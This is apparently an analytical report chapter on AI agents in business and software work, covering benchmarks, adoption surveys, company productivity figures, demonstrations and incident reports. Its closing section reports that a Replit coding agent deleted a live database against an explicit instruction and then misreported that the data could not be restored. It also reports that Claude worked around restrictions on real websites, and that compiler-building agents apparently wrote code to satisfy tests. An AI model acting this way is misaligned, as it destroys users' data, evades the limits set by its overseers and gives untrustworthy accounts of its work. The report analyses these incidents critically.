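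Suppose the agent solves 18 of the 30 issues in all five runs, eight in three of the five runs, and four in none. Its average success rate is 114 ÷ 150, or 76%, with a pass@5 of 87% and a pass^5 of 60%. The 95% margin of error on the average is about 13 points either way, because there are only 30 issues. The team can look for what the four unsolved issues have in common and keep similar work for people. The eight issues solved only some of the time may need better instructions, or tests that the agent can run itself. The single runs with rewordings and faults can detect a drop in success only if it is large.

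When a new model comes out, the team should test it on the same issues as the old one, because the difference between their scores is then much more precise than either score alone. In one comparison by Milletarì and Kundu, each model's average had a typical error of about 3 points, but the difference between the averages had an error of only 1 point.

The 90 clean runs on the 18 issues with perfect records are too little evidence for letting the agent handle that kind of work unsupervised, because the team would be choosing those issues for their good results. The team could instead keep reviewing every change of that kind and count the serious faults. If the first 300 changes have none, the rate of serious faults that reviewers can detect is probably below 1%. This requires no extra runs, because the team would have reviewed those changes anyway.

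## Agents at work outside software development

A software team can test a coding agent on issues the team has already resolved, because those issues come with tests and a known solution. Tasks such as preparing a loan file or a request to an insurer rarely come with either, but companies in banking, health care and retail report that agents do such work. Whether "agent" is a real category in these industries depends on what the systems do and how survey researchers count them.

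### What the builders say

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build AI agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Only 86 of the 306 described a system in production or in a pilot, and the main results cover those 86 systems and the 20 teams. The survey found agents in 26 fields. Technology, finance and corporate services were the most common, so some of the agents do software work.

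One interviewed team has an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need, and then identifies risks. The model works out how to do each step, but the developers fixed the order. Sixteen of the 20 teams used designs like this. Only one let its agent explore freely, in a sealed-off environment with strict automatic checks.

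In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Claude Code also took only around ten actions per message in Anthropic's logs, though the comparison is rough because a "step" and an "action" may not be the same thing. The surveyed agents seem to differ from coding agents more in who chooses the steps than in how many they take.

Most designs are also technically simple. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model without training it further, partly because they would have to repeat the training whenever the model changed. Switching to even a better model can break a working agent because the team has tailored its instructions and checks to the old one, so some teams keep old models running.

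Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own. They compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the results. In the survey, people checked the output of 74% of the systems, and a language model evaluated the output of 52%, usually alongside a person. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the 74% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points.

Builders named reliability as their main difficulty, which fits the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured on simulated customer service. Builders mostly dealt with unreliability by limiting the damage an agent could do. One company's agent investigates outages and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change the live system. About half of the surveyed agents serve their own company's employees, who can spot a mistake before a customer does.

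The study is good evidence of how working agents are built but poor evidence of how common they are, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and events for agent builders, and looked for deployments that had succeeded. Amazon, Google, SAP and other companies with products to sell helped fund the research. The data also predate the models of 2026. The researchers are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would not depend on builders' accounts of their own work.

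More recent cases look similar. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, while engineers check the output and decide what to do. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. The ride-hailing company Lyft sends fraud and safety cases to humans. It limits what its agents may do but doesn't prescribe every step they take, so fixed workflows may already be loosening. Lorica warns that most of the published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

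### What counts as having an agent

Every quarter, KPMG, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveys leaders of US firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Its *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reported that the share of firms with at least some agents in use had risen from 11% to 42% in two quarters. One quarter later, its *AI at Scale* (2026) put the share at 26%.

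The drop from 42% to 26% is unlikely to mean that more than a third of these firms switched off their agents in three months. KPMG says that leaders had adopted a stricter definition of a "true agent". That may be right, but if leaders used the term loosely in the autumn, loose usage also explains some of the earlier rise to 42%. The later survey had only 130 respondents, so a different mix of respondents could also have contributed to the drop. Accounting Today's *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025* compares the final 26% with the 11% at the start of the year, but a comparison with the 42% would have shown a large drop.

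The 2026 figures are higher, but they use a broader measure. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) reports that 62% of large firms were "deploying or developing" agents in the third quarter, up from 53% in the second. That 62% includes firms that have only started a prototype, although the article's summary says that these firms "now run AI agents".

Adoption figures can vary widely within one set of data, as in KPMG's worldwide survey of 2,110 executives. *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) reports that 32% of companies were deploying and scaling agents and another 27% were orchestrating several, for a total of 59%. But *Global AI Pulse* (2026) describes only about 11% of organisations as pulling ahead of the rest, because of how they build AI into their operations. The 11% is a judgement about AI in general rather than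 a measure of agent use, but it is closer to what many readers would take "adoption" to mean.

### Agent washing and Gartner's forecast

Vendors have their own reasons to sell simpler software as agents, a practice called agent washing. Suppose the online shop buys a "refund agent". If the product displays the refund policy whenever a customer types "refund", it is a chatbot. If it copies order numbers from emails into a form and presses the same three buttons every time, it is robotic process automation, an older kind of software that repeats fixed steps. An agent would look up the order, find that the parcel is missing, check the courier's records and choose between a refund and a replacement.

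Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to technology buyers, estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did (Cyprus Mail, *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped*, 2025). Even if "thousands" means two thousand, that is less than 7%.

The boundary between agents and ordinary automation is less clear than such a count implies. The insurance agent above can't choose its own sequence of steps, so under a strict definition it might be ordinary automation that uses a language model. Yet most of the working systems in the interviews had similar designs. Gartner itself said that many tasks sold as needing agents don't need them, according to The Nation's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*. Whether the refund product handles the missing parcel matters more to a buyer than its label.

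Gartner also forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value. It argued that most projects were early experiments and that models at the time were not mature enough to pursue complex goals on their own. In a poll it cited, 8% of respondents had invested nothing and 31% were waiting or unsure. These are reasons to expect many cancellations, but the 40% figure can't be derived from them, so it is best read as an analyst's judgement.

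The argument about immature models is weaker now than it was in June 2025, as the freelance projects below show. The argument about experiments has weakened less, but it applies to far more than agents. The energy research company Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached wide use, Lorica reports. If trials commonly end that way, a cancellation rate of 40% would be unremarkable. The forecast also depends on what companies call an agent, because one that scraps a mislabelled chatbot may count it as a cancelled agent.

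### Fewer agents and more approvals

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a sudden drop in trust. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let any agent change live systems after automated checks but without human approval. In July 2026, 75% either allowed this or planned to within a year. The figure fell to 56% in August.

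The two surveys had different respondents, all of them readers or panel members who chose to take part. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August, compared with 44% in July. This does not explain the drop, because they were the keener group in July and a larger share of them should have raised the August figure. Support within that group fell from 88% to 61%.

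The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which gives more reason for doubt. Companies rarely adopt tools that quickly, so the August sample probably differed from the July one in ways that job titles don't capture. The surveys did not follow the same organisations, although Plumb describes a shift "within the surveyed organizations". VentureBeat publishes the survey under its own research brand, so it has some incentive to present the 19-point fall as a real change rather than a difference between samples.

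The August answers are more useful on their own. Of all 140 respondents, 27% already let some low-risk agents make changes without review, 20% were working towards it, and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Most of the rest had no autonomous agents. The 56% figure therefore combines current practice with plans and leaves out companies without agents. Among organisations that test AI before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed, which is a good reason to keep a person in the process.

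Some early adopters have also cut back the number of agents. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed companies that a Fortune magazine survey ranked highly for their use of agents. Salesforce had cut its agents from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's internal use of its products. The technology services firm Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents, then decided it had learned little from the count and looked at whole business processes instead.

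The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was selective from the start and now uses agents in about ten areas. Its best result is in sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load. In six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line, and the company reports significant savings without giving a figure. Salesforce sells agents, so its account is also advertising, but admitting that most of its own agents were not worth keeping does not obviously help it sell them. Freeport-McMoRan has less to gain from exaggerating. None of the accounts includes a comparison group, and a ranking of leading users leaves out the companies that gave up on agents.

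### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, built a benchmark to test whether an agent could do a whole job to a client's satisfaction, which surveys can't show. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the job site Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, product design, audio editing and data analysis. Each project has the client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

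An agent gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

| Published | Best agent | Others |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | Grok 4, 2.1%; GPT-5, 1.7% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | Claude Opus 4.8, 8.3%; GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
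| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 21.3%; GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% |

The summer scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the model's suspension in June interrupted the evaluation, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The November scores appear in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of its own model. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) shows which score belongs to which rival model.

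In the first round, 2.5% meant six projects out of 240. Many of the failures were crude. Some files were corrupt, and one typical fault was a video of eight seconds where the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but that number is less reassuring than it looks. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree

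0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

of the time, simply because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers also audited every success, which is better protection against wrongly accepted work.

Part of the rise since then comes from a better set-up. For the summer round, the Center for AI Safety ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. It also gave the agents mouse and keyboard control, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. Coding harnesses could therefore also be used for floor plans and jewellery. But models with much the same set-up scored between 6.3% and 15.8% in that round, so the model matters a great deal too.

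Human judges are still necessary. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but that judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge could see this only by opening the 3D file.

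The time horizons that METR uses for coding don't work on these projects, because agents did no worse on the ones that had taken people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that clients would save 41.3% of their money, because they also pay for failed attempts. In the summer round, the Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If Fable 5.2 cost that much, a client who tried it first and hired a freelancer whenever it failed would pay on average, for a $200 project,

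150 + (1 − 0.413) × 200 ≈ $267,

which is more than the freelancer alone would charge. For a $633 project the same strategy would cost about $522 and save $111. Many attempts probably cost less than the cap, and prices keep falling, so the advantage is likely to spread to smaller jobs.

The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or cooperating with a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to accompany real usefulness, but note that its tasks are too well defined for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession. A freelance designer, for example, has to find out what the client wants before anyone can write the brief. Even so, the number of accepted projects rose from six to about 99 in a little over a year, which is hard to reconcile with the view that "agent" is only a label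 outside programming.

### Why coding came first

Programming already had most of what an agent needs to be useful without being fully reliable. If a coding agent writes code that gets an invoice date wrong, a test can fail within seconds and the agent can try again. Pan and colleagues found that such quick feedback is rare in other fields. Mistakes by an AI agent handling insurance may only come to light later, when a company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

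Programmers can also undo most mistakes. A faulty change affects nobody while it is on a separate branch, and a developer can revert it if it gets merged. The shop can't take back an email to 5,000 customers, and it may struggle to recover a refund. Finally, programmers were reviewing each other's pull requests long before agents existed, so they could review an agent's work the same way. A company that wants an agent to answer questions about staff benefits has to decide who will check the answers, and pay for their time.

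Much of the engineering described in the interviews is building substitutes for these advantages. Teams collect questions with known answers because they have no tests. They give an agent read-only access because they can't easily reverse its actions, and they require an expert's approval because no review process existed. Building these substitutes takes months in some fields, which helps explain why deployment there has been slower and more cautious.

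Better measurement probably reinforced coding's lead, since developers can most easily improve what they can score. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that AI benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor makes one of the benchmarks it counts and benefits if customers see gaps to fill, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. The effect of measurement is hard to separate from other causes, such as the enormous amount of public code available for training and the fact that the people who build agents are programmers, who notice at once when a coding tool fails.

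## Company figures, demonstrations and incident reports

The companies that build coding agents are also among their heaviest users, and they publish figures about their own work that outsiders can seldom check. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) points out that public knowledge of AI's part in AI research comes from patchy, voluntary company releases. Readers can ask what the company counted, what it compared the count with, who did the counting and what it left out. The same questions apply to videos of agents at work and to reports of agents going wrong.

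### Anthropic's share-of-code figures

In October 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. It also reported that each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) quotes both figures from an amended version of the filing. The counts are probably accurate, because the law punishes false statements in such documents, but it is less clear that they measure anything an investor should care about.

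The 90% figure is a share, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's total output rose or fell. It also depends on which code the company includes. In June, Claude was writing more than 80% of production code, according to The Decoder, while Anthropic's leadership put the share above 90% when it included scripts and experiments. The difference between June's 80% and September's 90% may therefore come from counting more kinds of code rather than from growth in Claude's share.

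The figure of 45 is harder to interpret because the previous figure was 8. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, compares code per quarter with 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an eightfold rise over 2024 in the code a typical engineer merged per day. If the filing uses the daily measure, code per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next (45 ÷ 8 ≈ 5.6). Engineers may have started running many more agents at once, or the filing may include code that the June figure left out.

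The filing's two figures can also be checked against each other. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code, so the 2024 level was almost entirely human work. If engineers still wrote that much by hand, they would account for about 2% of today's total (1 ÷ 45) and Claude for about 98%. If Claude's share were only just over 90%, engineers would be writing about 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024 (10% of 45), which is hard to believe. Either the true share is well above 90%, or the two figures are based on different units, such as changes and lines.

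Company figures also change as people repeat them. The website The State of AI traced how Anthropic's "80% of our code" turned into "80% of our engineers have moved to agents", though Anthropic had measured only the code.

### How 90% of the code can mean a small gain

If people write only a tenth of the code, that would imply each person is ten times as productive only if they still wrote as much by hand as before and every line from the agent was worth as much as one of theirs.

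Suppose a developer at the online shop spends 40 hours of a 100-hour project writing code and 60 hours on meetings, design and testing. An agent takes over 90% of the code, which used to take 36 hours, and instructing it and checking its work takes a quarter of that time. The same project now takes

60 + 4 + 36 ÷ 4 = 73 hours,

so the developer works 100 ÷ 73 ≈ 1.37 times as fast. The agent writes 90% of the code and the gain is 37%. Even if instructing and checking took no time at all, the gain would be 56%, because 64 of the 100 hours would remain.

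In this example the amount of code stays the same. At Anthropic it has grown sharply, but much of the extra code may be worth little. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would probably be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. An engineer who once checked a result by eye might now have an agent write a 500-line script to do it, then delete the script the same afternoon. Reviews and releases also limit finished output, as they do at other firms.

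The Next Web reports that in an internal poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing roughly four times as much with AI as without it. Developers in METR's first trial got the same kind of estimate badly wrong, and the poll's respondents work for the company that sells the tool.

Even a real fourfold gain in output per researcher would not make AI progress four times as fast, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run. Anthropic once estimated that the gain from faster staff would have to be about ten times larger than the one it observed to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author thinks progress would double if researchers' labour sped up about fivefold, so a real fourfold gain would come close to doubling it and would "radically"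 shorten the author's forecasts. The two sides disagree about how much human labour limits research, which measuring code output cannot settle.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

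METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores and has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understates how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

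METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. The article adds that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR had limited its estimate to well-specified tasks.

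Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence that AI R&D has accelerated at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to share its overall conclusions and lists what is missing. That makes the assessment more trustworthy than a figure from Anthropic alone, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment more seriously because METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's unreleased models also mattered to the finding. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

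Anthropic's own statements about speed had been more modest. Its August risk report said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code and made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher figure as plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

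A 45-fold rise in code and a doubling in the pace of progress can both be true, since they measure different things. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety rules treat a dramatic acceleration as a warning sign, which gives the company a reason to choose large numbers for investors and small ones for its risk reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

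### Who led the work

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of three kinds of measurement for the public. The other two cover how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power.

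"Led" is closer to what people want to know than "wrote", because it concerns decisions, but it's also much harder to count. Suppose an engineer asks for a faster training script, Claude tries six ideas overnight, and the engineer picks one in the morning. Claude did most of the work, but the engineer chose the goal and the result. A small change in the definition could reclassify many such cases. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the figure also depends on how they applied the definition. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

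The rise from under 1% in February to 26% is better evidence than the 26% figure alone. If the raters used the same definition throughout, a strict or generous one would distort both months' figures in the same direction, and the rise is too large to be explained by wording. But it is a poor basis for long forecasts, such as an extrapolation Mowshowitz quotes in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The tasks that agents took over first were probably the easiest to hand over, and the rest may go more slowly.

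### Google DeepMind's two accounts

AI's share of new code at Google has grown almost as fast. It was 25% in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, with developers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Parts of the work were becoming automatic, but people remained involved. According to the news site Decrypt, an internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

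That leaves about 12% of changes that an AI made without such help, at a company where AI writes most of the code. The two figures are compatible because one measures who wrote the code and the other measures whether anyone guided the change. A developer who rejects two attempts and rewrites the instructions has guided the change, even if the model wrote every line of the final version.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November, and notes that Kavukcuoglu did not say the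 process runs without people.

The later models may have benefited from help that the October report came too early to measure. Kavukcuoglu may also have used "major factor" for an effect that would not count as a significant acceleration of the whole process by the report's standard. The interview does not include an estimate of the effect's size, and four versions of one generation in five weeks are not four separate advances. As at Anthropic, the occasion may have influenced the wording, because acceleration raises an awkward question about risk in a safety report but makes the laboratory look successful in a newspaper interview. The report deserves more weight on the period up to October because it at least refers to measurements.

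| Figure | What it counts | Compared with | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Contributions to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Nothing | Anthropic |
| Over 45 times | Code per engineer per day | 2024 | Anthropic |
| About 4 times | Researchers' own output | Their guess at output without AI | Anthropic's research staff |
| 26% | Research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% six months earlier | Anthropic's models |
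| About 2 times | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 | METR |
| About 88% | Google DeepMind's code changes that needed a person | Nothing | Google DeepMind |

### Demonstrations that outsiders checked

In a demonstration, outsiders can at least look at the product. They usually can't see how many attempts came before it. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in 20 attempts with a probability of

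1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%,

so a company with a weak agent and some patience can nearly always produce a good video.

In March 2024 Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, which involved running a program that finds damage in photographs of roads. The programmer Carl Brown went through the video step by step on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. The client had asked for instructions for running the program on a rented Amazon machine, and Devin did not deliver any. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in files it had created. Brown did the job in about 36 minutes, while the times visible in the video suggested that Devin had taken hours.

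Brown could judge only what the video showed, and he was an experienced programmer. But his check showed that the client would not have got the finished job promised in the video. Devin was still an advance for its time, solving 13.86% of a random quarter of SWE-bench's tasks when earlier systems had managed less than 5%. In January 2025 three researchers at the company Answer.AI published a fuller test, in which Devin succeeded on three of 20 tasks and failed on 14, while the other three results were unclear. Devin now runs on far stronger models, so neither check is evidence of how well it works today.

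In January 2026 Cursor reported that hundreds of agents had spent about a week building a web browser from scratch, writing over a million lines of code. Cursor's staff had designed the system so that some agents planned the work and others carried it out. Programmers who downloaded the code soon found that it didn't compile and that the project's automatic checks had been failing. Cursor fixed the code within days. Willison then got the browser running, and it displayed real web pages legibly, with obvious glitches.

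The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" was also too strong, because it used existing components from Servo, an open-source browser engine, to read web pages and their style rules. The agents wrote a great deal of code around those components, but one of Servo's developers thought the design so poor that it could never support a real browser. Most headlines repeated the million-line count, which was the least informative part of the experiment. The experiment did establish that agents could keep a huge project growing for a week and end up with something that ran after repairs.

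**Anthropic's C compiler.** A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can carry out. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had built one for the language C in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 worth of computing. The copies had no internet access and wrote 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working version of Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code, and passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

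Carlini reported that he wrote no compiler code but spent much of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, he had the established compiler GCC build most of the files and Claude's compiler build the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to be in the files Claude's compiler had built, so each agent could work on a different fault. He also reported that the compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and that the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

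Outsiders confirmed the achievement but also found limits. Some users could not compile even a program that prints "Hello world", because the compiler looked for standard files in the wrong place on their machines. In one independent test, it compiled the database program SQLite correctly, but the resulting program took about two hours to run a set of queries that took about ten seconds when SQLite was compiled with GCC. Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used compiler system LLVM, compared the compiler to a competent textbook design and saw signs that the agents had written some parts to satisfy the tests.

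The compiler is the most convincing of these demonstrations because Anthropic published the code and Carlini was the first to name its faults. It is also an unusually favourable project because C has a written standard, decades of tests and a trusted compiler to compare against. The online shop has no correct version of its software that an agent could use to find its mistakes.

### When a claim is false

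Regulators can act against a company that makes false claims about its product. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had told investors that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto accepted an order to stop such violations without admitting or denying the findings, and paid no fine.

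The case depended on whose help counted as human intervention. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that Presto first advertised that over 95% of orders were taken without any human intervention, then changed the claim to exclude only intervention by restaurant staff. Workers outside the restaurants, some of them in the Philippines, were helping with more than 70% of orders. This resembles agent washing, except that the product relied on people instead of old software. However, a regulator can do little about a true figure that readers misunderstand, and Anthropic's 90% appears to be true.

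### Incidents and how often they happen

Reports of failures need the same scrutiny as reports of success. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran commands that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

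Many news stories quoted the agent's apology, in which it wrote that it had panicked. A model produces such text afterwards in answer to a question, so it is no evidence of what caused the deletion. The commands the agent ran are better evidence, and they point to the harness as well as the model. Replit had given the agent access to the live database, and only Lemkin's written instruction protected the data. If the test and live databases had been separate, the same mistake would have erased only test data.

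The incident showed that a commercial agent could destroy live data against an explicit instruction, but not how often this happens. Nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without harm, and those sessions rarely make the news. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, damage that was hard to undo occurred about once in 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a tool with a million sessions a day would cause more than 500 such episodes daily. Frequent alarming reports are therefore compatible with a low risk in any one session.

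On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a larger set of cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

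The company that built the model also found the cases, judged how serious they were and decided what to publish. It had little to gain from inventing them, so their existence is not in doubt. Its judgment that they were "minimal" is less certain, since website owners might disagree and the report can include only actions that somebody noticed. Evaluations also deliberately put models into unusual situations, so they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in ordinary work. Estimating that rate would require the number of sessions as well as the number of failures, and a search of the sessions in which nobody complained. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations report incidents, with access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.
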